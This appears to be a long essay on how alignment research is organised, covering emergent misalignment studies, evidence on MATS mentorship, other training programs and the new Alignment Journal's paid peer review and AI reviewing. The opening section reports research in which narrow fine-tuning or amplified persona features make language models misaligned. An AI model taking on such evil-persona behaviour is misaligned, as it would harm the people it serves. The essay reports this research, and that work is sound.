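This work was easy to build on because researchers released their data. Betley and colleagues published their datasets and code, and Li and colleagues trained on the insecure code and all three of the MATS fellows' datasets. Rao and colleagues found the problem with answer length by extending the financial dataset. The leaders of ARC's estimation contest, by contrast, had a financial reason not to publish.

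Only OpenAI could look inside GPT-4o, and few organizations outside the big companies could train a model as Anthropic did and then use it on their own safety research. But some of the labs' advantage was temporary. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn published *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a similar analysis of four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Open training data made that search possible. The paper came out 14 months after OpenAI's.

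Outsiders still depend on companies in less obvious ways. Betley's discovery relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company could restrict at any time, and the open-weight models come from companies such as Alibaba, Google and Meta.

### Whether experiments can settle conceptual questions

A skeptic could reasonably say that this case has little to do with independent researchers or conceptual problems. Nonprofit, university and company staff did most of the work, and they could make progress without agreeing on what misalignment is, because they could use an AI judge to score models' answers to a set of questions.

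The finding came from a cheap experiment that nobody had planned, and it changed how researchers think about generalization, meaning what a model learns from its training beyond the examples themselves. Many now ask what skill a dataset teaches and also what kind of character would give its answers. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that the work supported a growing suspicion that current alignment methods are "highly superficial".

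The discussion of the excrement experiment shows how much the experiments helped. One reader suggested that fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, which may be fragile because the original training text contains little like it. Another proposed nearly the opposite, that the training text contains so much about how chatbots talk that strange answers lead the model to play an evil one. The second reader was concerned that each of them found their own explanation plausible.

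Experiments could at least test the first explanation, the loss of safety training, and they showed that it can't be the whole cause. OpenAI had already found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Betley and colleagues later found it in an open-weight model that had never been trained as an assistant, though they had to put their questions inside programming tasks to get usable answers.

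The second explanation has been harder to settle because researchers mean different things by a persona. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models behaved differently from models that had only been told to act evil, and rejected the persona explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends it, but treats a persona as a pattern in the model's internal workings that exists before fine-tuning, so both could be right about what they measured.

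## MATS: what mentors add

The fellows who made emergent misalignment cheap to study came from MATS, which gives newcomers a mentor, money and computing time. If mentors greatly improve newcomers' work, a network of independent researchers without mentors has a serious weakness. But a mentor who supplies the research question also makes a newcomer less independent. Nobody has used a proper comparison group to measure what mentors do for alignment researchers, so the best evidence comes from older sciences.

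### What students take from their mentors

Famous scientists attract the best students, who might have done well under anyone. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to account for this by grouping mentors who matched on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They counted only the students of that mentor who graduated before the prize, so none of them could have chosen the mentor because of it.

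The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely as the others to win a prize. The figure fell to 2.1 when Ma and colleagues accounted for differences such as the students' own citations and co-authors. The adjustment lowers the figure even more for "superstars", who had won a prize, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences and were among the most cited quarter of their field. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) reports that a future prizewinner's students were almost six times as likely to reach this level, but the adjusted figure is 1.5.

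Brian Uzzi, one of the three, told Kellogg Insight that good mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to come up with a research question or work with collaborators. That is plausible, but the adjusted figures compare students with similar citation counts. If one of two such students is twice as likely to win a prize, the mentor may have taught that student to do better work than citation counts reflect, or may have introduced the student to people who award prizes.

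Students did best when they left their mentor's topics and wrote only a small part of their work with the mentor. In the model, a student who wrote every paper with the mentor had nearly 80 percent lower odds of a prize than one who wrote none with the mentor. This may be partly because the most capable students are the most likely to work independently. Still, it fits part of Nate Soares's argument about alignment, that the strongest newcomers start new directions rather than speed up existing ones. It also suggests that an established researcher might help a newcomer start a direction the researcher would never have chosen, a possibility Soares didn't consider.

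The future prizewinners' students pulled ahead only about ten years after graduating. Until then, they published less than the others, and their work received an average of 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the others' work. MATS began in the winter of 2021–22, so if its mentors have a similar effect, it would be too early to see most of it.

### When professors and colleagues disappear

Matching can't rule out that students noticed something about their mentors that the 11 measures missed. The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors, which began in 1933, provides a stronger test. Within two years, the government had removed 41 of the 224 mathematics professors at German universities. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost nobody.

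*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals to study 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in departments that didn't. The government did not choose which professors to dismiss based on how promising their students were, so the comparison gives better evidence of cause and effect. He measured a department's quality by how often later authors cited its professors' work. The table shows his estimates of the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in quality.

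| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points higher |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points higher |
| Had at least one lifetime citation | 30% | 16 percentage points higher |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 more |

These effects are large, but they were measured for whole departments, not individual supervisors. Most of the dismissed professors soon left the country and could hardly keep supervising, so some students lost their supervisor partway through a dissertation, which is probably worse than having a weaker supervisor all along.

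Established scientists seem to have coped much better. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) found no sign that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. In an earlier draft, Waldinger (2008) also studied the loss of co-authors. Losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, but only if the two had written together in the previous four years. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for him to include them.

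*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found a similar pattern in modern biomedicine. It followed 5,267 co-authors, all at American medical schools, of 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly while still active. The co-authors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 percent compared with that of similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died, and it didn't recover.

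The loss was the same whether or not co-authors had worked in the same place as the dead scientist, but it was about ten percentage points larger for the quarter whose topics were closest to the scientist's than for the rest. The effect also faded with experience, and Azoulay and colleagues could not detect it in people more than 25 years past their degree. They found little evidence that the eminent scientists had mattered mainly because they could steer grants or make introductions, and concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

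Together, these studies suggest that beginners need good people around them more than established researchers need colleagues nearby. Waldinger drew this contrast himself and suggested that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. However, he followed students through their whole careers but the remaining professors only until 1938. In the biomedical study, the decline took three or four years to become detectable, so five years may have been too short to see all of the professors' losses.

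People who already have a doctorate may also count as beginners. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, and found that mentors after the doctorate mattered more to their success than mentors during it. Someone with a doctorate in physics who moves into alignment might therefore benefit from a mentor as much as a recent graduate would.

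This evidence is encouraging for experienced independent alignment researchers. They may need only a few collaborators, living anywhere, who work on related questions. A newcomer who knows nobody is in a much worse position. Forum readers may catch a mistake in a finished post, but they rarely see the ideas the newcomer considered before writing it. A mentor could explain why most of those ideas weren't worth a month's work.

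### How MATS works

MATS is a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so most mentors have only one or two fellows. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from UK AISI, and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Each fellow also has a research manager from MATS's staff who supports their work alongside the mentor.

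For its 12-week program in summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In 2026 MATS also added a ten-week autumn program, bringing the total to three a year, and raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month, which is more than the monthly stipend of $5,000. The computing budget mainly helps fellows who run experiments, because those working on how to define a goal have little use for that much computing.

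A place is hard to get. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). This analysis is unsigned, but MATS or someone working for it almost certainly produced it, because it uses the program's private application records and mentors' ratings to recommend changes to the next round. It describes three stages:

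1. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short.
2. Language models scored the rest. For experimental research, the score was 50 percent research skill, 35 percent technical ability and 15 percent soft skills.
3. The remaining applicants chose particular mentors, who ranked them.

The research score also depended on how closely an applicant's experience matched the work of the mentors they had chosen. Applicants with a direct match kept their full score, while those with distant experience kept only 60 percent of it. For example, an applicant for experimental research who scored 80 for research skill but had distant experience would drop to 48, which lowers the overall score by 16 points out of 100. The rule favors applicants who already resemble their mentors, although MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes might overlook. Mentors do have good reason to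 want people who can start quickly.

The scores only roughly predicted who would do well. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Results on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the people admitted.

### What became of the alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed participants in its first four programs, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Of these, 78 percent were still working in alignment, with 49 percent in jobs or internships and 29 percent (about 21 people) doing independent research.

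More than half of the alumni didn't reply, so the 78 percent figure could be far off. The true share would be about 36 percent if none of them had stayed in the field, and about 90 percent if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field are probably less inclined to fill in a survey about it, so 78 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a LessWrong post. Most of those who had published thought the publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Sixty-three percent of respondents had met a research collaborator there. That may be the most relevant result for a decentralized network, because scientists in the studies of dismissals and deaths depended so much on co-authors.

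Eighty-two percent of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. Mentors with little time or experience were the least useful. These answers are some evidence that MATS doesn't work mainly by pairing newcomers with eminent people. Independent researchers who shared an office for three months might get part of the same benefit, although they wouldn't have MATS's selection process to choose their peers.

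Several comments describe what working alone is like. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS made a huge difference. Another had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful. A third had about ten project ideas and planned to start with those that connected to other people's work, so that the results would add to it. They didn't want to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion".

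A few respondents thought MATS had set them back. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their existing job. Another came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether finding that out was useful.

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers. It also reported that about 80 percent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety startups. The announcement didn't include a response rate or the method behind the 80 percent figure. The category is also broader than the 2024 survey's because it includes security, so the similar percentages don't show that the share has held steady.

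### Reading the 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The survey over-represents engaged and successful alumni, according to the analysis of it on the same unsigned site as the selection figures. The analysis doesn't give a response rate.

The analysis of how MATS helped its alumni draws conclusions that don't match its numbers. According to the text, connections and a stronger résumé dominated, and people named skills less often. But research or technical skill has the most mentions in the table (32), followed by a stronger résumé (30), connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13). Credentials and contacts come out ahead only if one adds several categories together, which may count some respondents more than once. The safest conclusion is that alumni credited MATS with both skills and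 credentials.

The employment figures are harder to use. The text puts the share of respondents who worked at AI safety organizations at 50 to 80 percent or more, while the table puts it between 83 and 100 percent for every cohort. The table also lists all 18 respondents from one recent cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94 percent of them as working at AI safety organizations. Some people could reasonably count as both, but so much overlap suggests that the categories are too loose or that someone miscoded the responses. The figures therefore can't show how many alumni ended up at AI companies, which is what one would most like to know.

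### Why the surveys can't show what MATS caused

Even a perfect survey that every alumnus answered wouldn't settle the main question, which is how many of them would have worked on AI safety without MATS. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, and people apply because they already want to work on AI safety. Many would have found another way in. If 80 percent of fellows stay in the field and 60 percent of equally able applicants without a place also enter it, MATS has changed the careers of 20 percent of its fellows. That share falls to 5 percent if 75 percent of those applicants enter the field.

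MATS asked alumni what they would have done without the program, but they can only guess, and those who enjoyed it and got a job afterward will naturally give it credit. A founder of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, gave one of the more careful answers. They found the effect very hard to judge, but thought that something like their research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, more than a year later.

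MATS could do much better than this with information it already has. It put about 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026. Since its scores predict performance poorly, many of those who never got a place were probably as able as some who did. MATS could follow both groups for several years and compare them. It could also hold a lottery among applicants near the cutoff, which would hardly weaken its selection because it can't reliably tell those applicants apart.

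Comparing MATS alumni with rejected applicants could still exaggerate the benefit to the field. Suppose an alignment team has one vacancy and hires an alumnus instead of a rejected applicant. The alumnus's career looks better and the applicant's looks worse, but the field has the same number of researchers either way. This is a particular concern if MATS mainly improves résumés. If it teaches people to do better research, the field gains even when the number of jobs is fixed.

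### AI Safety Camp and Refine

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, requires much less of everyone involved. Someone proposes a project and leads a small team that works on it part time for a few months, usually online. The leader may be only slightly more experienced than the team, so the camp depends less on eminent researchers.

Arb Research assessed the camp in 2024, using a survey and what it could find out about former participants' careers. It estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants had become AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. This percentage and MATS's 80 percent measure different things, because Arb tried to leave out people who would have become researchers anyway, while MATS counted them. Arb's estimate is rough, because it too relied partly on what participants believed, but it is a better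 measure of a program's effect than MATS's figure.

The programs also share people, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was working on an AI Safety Camp project at the time. If that person later becomes a researcher, both programs could count it as a success.

Refine was a more direct attempt to produce independent conceptual researchers. Adam Shimi started it in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, after seeing newcomers converge on the same obvious direction. It paid people for three months to find and develop new conceptual approaches to alignment and to get funding for them. Participants were supposed to leave with their own line of research, whereas MATS fellows usually join a mentor's.

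Refine ran for only one small cohort, which is too little evidence to say whether the idea was wrong, but it illustrates why the idea is hard to test. Someone who runs experiments with a mentor can have a paper after three months, while someone who develops a new conceptual approach in that time may not know for years whether it leads anywhere. A funder has to decide about the next cohort long before then.

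### Independents or future staff

MATS can be seen as a remedy for the network's greatest weakness. It takes people at the stage when mentors seem to matter most and introduces them to collaborators they can work with for years. One alumnus reported a "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. The work on emergent misalignment shows that fellows' results can also be useful to people outside the program, including at AI companies.

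A less favorable view is that MATS takes people who might have worked on their own questions and trains them to work on their mentors'. In the 2024 survey, alumni with jobs in alignment outnumbered independent researchers by about five to three. MATS also quotes two unnamed alumni who said they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the initial training that gives a model most of its abilities, though one also worked on alignment. Institutions usually supply the question, the money and the mentor, so much of the credit for a fellow's paper belongs to MATS and the mentor's employer.

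The second view assumes that these people would otherwise have been independent, but many didn't want to be. In the 2024 survey, 39 percent of respondents chose job recommendations as something that would help them. With the Long-Term Future Fund closing, a newcomer who turned down MATS to work alone for a year would also have trouble finding funding. For many fellows, the realistic alternative may have been a job outside alignment.

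Alumni who start organizations don't fit either view. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and says the group almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Founders answer to staff and donors, but they choose their own questions and can hire newcomers who would otherwise have nobody to learn from. If MATS is right that about a tenth of its alumni have co-founded startups, it has probably created more new research directions than its critics would expect, though some of those startups may be pursuing a mentor's idea.

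The most successful students in the study by Ma and colleagues left their mentors' topics, but nobody seems to have checked how often MATS fellows do. MATS could compare what fellows publish two or three years after the program with what their mentors publish. If most fellows have moved on to their own questions, then the three months they spent on someone else's question served as a short apprenticeship. If most are still working on their mentors' questions, MATS is adding people to existing directions. That can be very useful in experimental work, where more people can run more tests, but it helps less with conceptual problems, where the hope is that somebody will find a direction the current mentors have missed.

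## From forum votes to paid peer review: the Alignment Journal

Independent researchers have mostly relied on whoever happens to read their posts to find mistakes, while a MATS fellow has a mentor who can point them out before anyone else sees the draft. In October 2026 a group of academics and alignment researchers opened the Alignment Journal, which pays experts to review papers and publishes a reviewer's summary with each one. The journal is too new to have a track record, so the case for it rests on the weaknesses of forums, two small trials and what other sciences have learned about communities that check their own work.

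### How forums judge research

Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum vote and comment on posts. Votes quickly help determine which posts most people see, but they don't show that anyone has checked the argument. The false proof about natural latents received 127 points and stood for about eight weeks before two readers refuted it.

Each winter, LessWrong members also review posts that are at least a year old and vote on which have held up. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* highlights a review, by Adam Shimi and two other volunteers, of a post about what AI developers could build with a trillion times as much computing power. The post described training one system on every game in a large online store. One reviewer thought that AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, had needed hand-designed rewards, which would be impractical for thousands of games. The reviewers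 checked and found that AlphaStar had learned its rewards by imitating human players, which removed at least part of the problem. They suggested that the post should have explained this.

A good journal referee does the same kind of checking, but this post got it only because three people chose to do it. Money may persuade more people to review. LessWrong offered prizes for reviews, and in the comments on *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, a student without a job said they had given up on writing one but would finish it if they could still win a prize. They called $100 for a couple of hours' work "a pretty big deal".

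The Alignment Forum's founders had considered starting a journal. In a 2018 passage that Pablo (2022) quotes in a wiki entry, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that a forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Review on a forum can be more comprehensive because anyone interested can comment on a post, while a journal editor has to guess which two or three readers would be best. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a progress report from the organizers of an alignment conference, credits forums with the same strength and adds that authors can keep updating a post after publishing it.

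The founders of the Alignment Journal agree that forums are fast and that a few papers on them get deep scrutiny, but they say this attention is very uneven. By their account, less popular work often gets no careful expert review, and experts get little reward for reviewing it because universities regard forum reviews as informal. They don't think academic venues fill the gap. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, while machine learning conferences favor short-term gains in capability and rush their reviewers. This fits John Wentworth's experience that newcomers to the forum often had to ask for feedback, but the founders give no figures. Someone could test the claim by counting how many posts in a random sample of technical posts received a substantive comment from an expert.

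### How well close communities check themselves

Extra comments would help less if the commenters all thought alike. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) measured how much this matters in biomedicine.

"Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results" examined 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. It checked each claim against a large set of automated experiments and counted it as replicated if the effect went in the same direction. The claims replicated 56 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from random matching.

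Danchev and colleagues studied communities using 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and an effect that held up across the robots' different experimental conditions. They called a community centralized if a few people had written most of the papers about a claim. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralized communities had about a 45 percent higher predicted probability of replicating. Widely supported claims that only a centralized community had studied were no more likely to replicate than claims from a single paper.

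The odds that a claim replicated were 0.36 times as high in the most centralized communities as in the least centralized. For example, if a claim from the least centralized community had a 75 percent chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), a claim from the most centralized community would have about a 52 percent chance.

One likely reason is that people rarely contradict themselves or their co-authors. Two papers about the same claim agreed 98.9 percent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 percent if they didn't. But the study can't prove that centralization causes unreliable results. Strong effects may attract many separate laboratories and also be easier to replicate, which would produce the same pattern.

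It isn't obvious whether alignment researchers should count as centralized. Danchev and colleagues measured independence by how little the papers on a claim overlapped in authors, methods and references. They didn't look at employers, though that is how independent researchers are most scattered. If two papers each cite 20 works and share 10 of them, they cite 30 different works in total, so their references overlap by a third. Less overlap of any of the three kinds went with more replication, though centralization and the number of supporting papers accounted for most of this association when all the factors were analyzed together.

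Alignment researchers who have never written a paper together would do well on shared authors but probably much worse on shared references, since many of them learned the subject from the same forum posts. Individual topics can also be centralized. Wentworth and David Lorell wrote most of the work on natural latents, and it took two other people to find the flaw. The study therefore suggests that having no common employer counts somewhat in the network's favor, but that agreement among people who read the same forum is weaker evidence than it looks.

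The comparison is imperfect because Danchev and colleagues could check published claims against experiments run outside the community, whereas no similar check exists for a disputed definition of a goal. The closest substitute is probably a competent reader from another field with no stake in the answer, and the journal's founders want to recruit such readers.

### Two trial runs

The journal grew out of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that about 120 people attended in Berkeley in 2024. Its organizers took more than eight months to publish nine of the papers. They had required everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes the delay as "silly" and the work as onerous for people who had other priorities.

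For the next conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a summary of the paper's contributions and weaknesses for potential readers. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the abstract, the total came to roughly $850 a paper.

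The organizers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the reviewer abstracts, but there was very little conflict. First reports arrived promptly, while replies after the conference were slow. The founders of the Alignment Journal suggest that paying for the whole exchange, not just the first report, might help, but they acknowledge that the conference deadline may explain the difference in speed. When they described the trial, they had not yet sent the payments or asked participants about them. The trial also had no unpaid comparison group, so it shows that the procedure can work but not that payment improved the reviews.

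The abstracts are better evidence. One is about a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, which grew out of the decision theory Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in 2009. Demski wanted to define a fair decision problem, one in which a way of making decisions is judged only by the decisions it leads to. The people who studied cooperating programs had the same difficulty when they tried to define the best program.

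The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, said that the paper's main contribution was its definition and warned that readers hoping for surprising theorems might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He also pointed out an important assumption behind the result, which is that Demski's framework treats two copies of an agent that see different things in the same way as one agent that might see either. Updateless decision theory regards these cases as alike, but some rival theories don't, so the framework is less useful for deciding between the theories.

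A vote count doesn't give readers this information. A reader who already accepts updateless decision theory learns that the paper may be worth the effort, and a skeptic learns which assumption to examine. Neither has to wait for the field to agree on the right theory. But this is only one example, and the journal's founders picked it to show the format at its best.

### Who runs the journal and what it accepts

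The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, who for now make its scholarly decisions by consensus. Several are professors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Tim Rudner at the University of Toronto, Andrew Saxe at University College London and Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford, who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet gave up a permanent university post and now heads research at Timaeus. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the five people Nate Soares named as having their own research directions, works at two small research organizations. The other two are Seth Lazar and Jan Kulveit. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, manage operations.

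The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money, and NTT Research provides in-kind support. The journal charges neither authors nor readers, and authors don't need an affiliation.

The editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem can meet this standard, and so can a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They judge submissions by three criteria:

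1. Correctness: the claims must deserve belief, and the paper must state serious caveats prominently.
2. Insight: the paper must improve the understanding of intelligent systems. It doesn't have to be new in the usual strict sense, so a good synthesis can qualify.
3. Value: for at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing to read now.

The third criterion suits a field where people disagree about which questions to study, because a paper needs to matter to only some researchers.

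The editors also say they want more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations and attempts at formalization that failed for reasons the author can explain. Much of the most useful work by independent researchers fits this description. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood's list of failed proof strategies could save someone weeks, but a newcomer might never find it in a forum's archives. The ELK contest produced many counterexamples that survive mainly as summaries.

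The journal would probably have been less useful early in a line of research. Its editors reject position essays and research agendas without review unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so the 2009 arguments about whether two rational agents should trust each other would have had little chance. By 2012, however, Vladimir Slepnev had a theorem and an unfinished draft but didn't know how to write an academic paper. An editor could have found him a logician, and a reviewer from economics might have recognized that others had already published on programs that read each other's code.

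### How much a reviewer earns

The founders expect to pay reviewers between $500 and $2,000 each. Under one schedule they proposed, the base rate is $100 plus $20 a page, and an excellent review earns double. Reviewers have four weeks and get $100 for each week they finish early. Writing the reviewer abstract earns another $300. The table applies this schedule to a 20-page paper.

| Payment | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the abstract |
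|---|---|---|
| Base rate | $500 | $500 |
| Excellence bonus | None | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | None | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours before they found the flaw in the natural latents proof. For that much work, these fees come to $30 and $75 an hour. The lower rate would do little to attract an engineer at an AI company, but either could help someone living on small grants.

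Researchers normally review papers without pay. FORRT's *Diamond Reviewer Pledge* cites an estimate that the time US researchers donated to peer review in 2020 was worth $1.5 billion. The founders of the Alignment Journal think an average of about $3,000 a paper for peer review is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That argument works only if paid reviews are better than free ones, which their trial couldn't show.

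The founders acknowledge that paying reviewers could cause problems. Reviewers might argue about whether their work was excellent, editors might reward their friends, and outsiders might see the payments as one more way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Many government scientists and foreign students can't accept payment, so the founders would let them direct it to a charity. The founders are prepared to stop paying reviewers if the payments do more harm than good.

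Paying by the page also gives reviewers a small reason to prefer long papers and editors a reason to prefer short ones. The excellence bonus may cause more trouble than the speed bonus, because an editor has to decide whether a colleague's report was worth an extra $500.

### The first submissions

The editors first invited selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open. At that point the journal listed four papers under review and had not published any.

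One of the four papers extends an earlier theorem about agents that achieve a wide range of goals almost perfectly. According to the theorem, anyone who can question such an agent can approximately reconstruct its environment from the answers, so the agent must contain a model of that environment. The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can observe everything relevant. The new paper drops both assumptions, and the journal's editors hope to attract more cumulative work of this kind.

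The editors wanted nine reviewers for the four papers but had three, and two of the papers had none. A shortage on opening day is weak evidence about the journal, but finding reviewers is a common problem. In a 2016 survey, 75 percent of editors chose it as the hardest part of their job. The journal therefore shows papers publicly while they are under review and lets anyone volunteer to review them, though the editors still decide who is qualified. This borrows a forum's main advantage, that interested readers come forward by themselves.

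Reinforcement learning, a larger neighboring field, has moved in the same direction. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced on October 29 that it would accept papers throughout the year instead of setting a single conference deadline. Its organizers had found that when they assigned all reviewers at once, they chose people who were available but did not necessarily know the subject.

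### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

Language models make it easy to produce a paper that looks competent, but a careful reader still needs hours to find out whether it is. Reviews have the same problem. PREreview, a site where people review preprints, is rewriting its rules because some members post reviews that seem to be AI-written without saying so, while others declare that they used AI but publish several reviews very quickly. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site expects people to write all reviews and wants to make AI use clear without punishing it.

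The Alignment Journal is more permissive. Authors and reviewers may use AI as much as they like, but they remain responsible for what they submit. Its founders think a ban would be impossible to enforce and would deprive researchers of useful tools. Riedel expects the editors to reject weak submissions by hand at first, whether or not AI wrote them. He considers it an open question how soon they will need automated help.

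The founders are working on a system that looks for mistakes an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a faulty calculation. If it proves accurate, it could return a flagged paper to its author before an editor sees it. The author could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. Editors may also use software that detects AI-generated text, but only as a reason to look more closely at a paper.

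They also plan to get a specialized AI report on each paper, for about $30. Human reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions.

The best evidence on AI reviews comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference where all 22,977 papers that went to full review received an AI review. The reviews cost less than $1 each. Survey respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. Forty-seven percent of reviewers said the AI caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49 percent said it missed things that people would catch. The most common complaint was that the AI was poor at judging whether a paper was new or important.

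At ICLR 2025, another major conference, an AI model commented privately on draft reviews instead of on the papers. It flagged vague criticism and questions already answered in the paper. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised ones 89 percent of the time.

These results suggest that AI could soon take over much of the error-checking in conceptual papers, especially where an argument depends on a calculation. They are less encouraging about AI's ability to judge whether a definition captures anything important, which is usually what people disagree about.

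AI may be more useful for finding human reviewers. Standard software identifies related papers partly by their citations, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. A language model might detect the similarity. This could correct a weakness of independent research, since Slepnev missed the academic literature on his own subject because he searched for the wrong keywords. The founders have only anecdotal reports that this use of AI works.

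### When AI help is unreliable

Independent researchers increasingly use AI to do the research as well as to check it, and they have fewer colleagues who might notice the AI's mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean catches only some of these mistakes. It will reject a false proof, but it can't check a model's report that a search found no counterexample. If the search was careless, the researcher may believe a false conjecture or give up on a promising approach.

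Negative results are especially vulnerable to an incomplete search, so a journal that wants more of them should ask how thoroughly the AI searched. Authors could check this by giving the same task to several models or including a few problems whose answers they already know.

### Repeating experiments

Formal review can't replace replication, because a referee usually has to trust that the experiments happened as described. The journal's editors ask authors to share their data and code, and want the reviewer abstract to warn readers when either is missing. When the organizers were planning the journal, they didn't intend to publish replications of experiments, but its scope now includes refutations of published results.

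Cancer researchers have tried to replicate important findings systematically. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that dozens of replications led to a definitive understanding of "precisely zero of the original findings". The researchers repeated most experiments only once, so they learned a good deal about the field but only a little about each result. With the same money, they could have tested a few findings many times and learned a good deal about those findings but only a little about the field.

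This choice would be easier in AI safety, where one person can sometimes repeat an experiment in an afternoon. A program could repeat many findings once, then retest the important ones with different models, datasets and scoring methods. The variations would matter more than the number of repetitions. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* uses a mathematical model of research to show that a result can survive repeated confirmation and still be wrong. For example, if every study of emergent misalignment used the same AI judge, all of them could repeat its mistakes.

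### Whether a journal brings back the gatekeepers

Some people became independent researchers partly to avoid referees. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, they see academia as slow, incremental, preoccupied with credentials and unwilling to confront hard problems, while academics see alignment research as sloppy and prone to reinventing old ideas. The paper finds substantial truth in many of the criticisms on both sides.

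Researchers can still share work that the journal rejects, since they have to post a preprint before submitting and can discuss it on a forum. The forums have gatekeepers too, as only approved members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. An author with a sound theorem but few followers might do better with two paid reviewers than with a forum vote.

The greater danger is that other people will treat publication as a requirement. The founders want the journal to help funders and outsiders recognize the best research. That would help a donor who can't follow the mathematics, but independent researchers have often won grants by showing in forum posts that they understood the problem. If funders ask for journal papers instead, someone with a promising but unfinished idea will be worse off, even if the journal treats every submission fairly.

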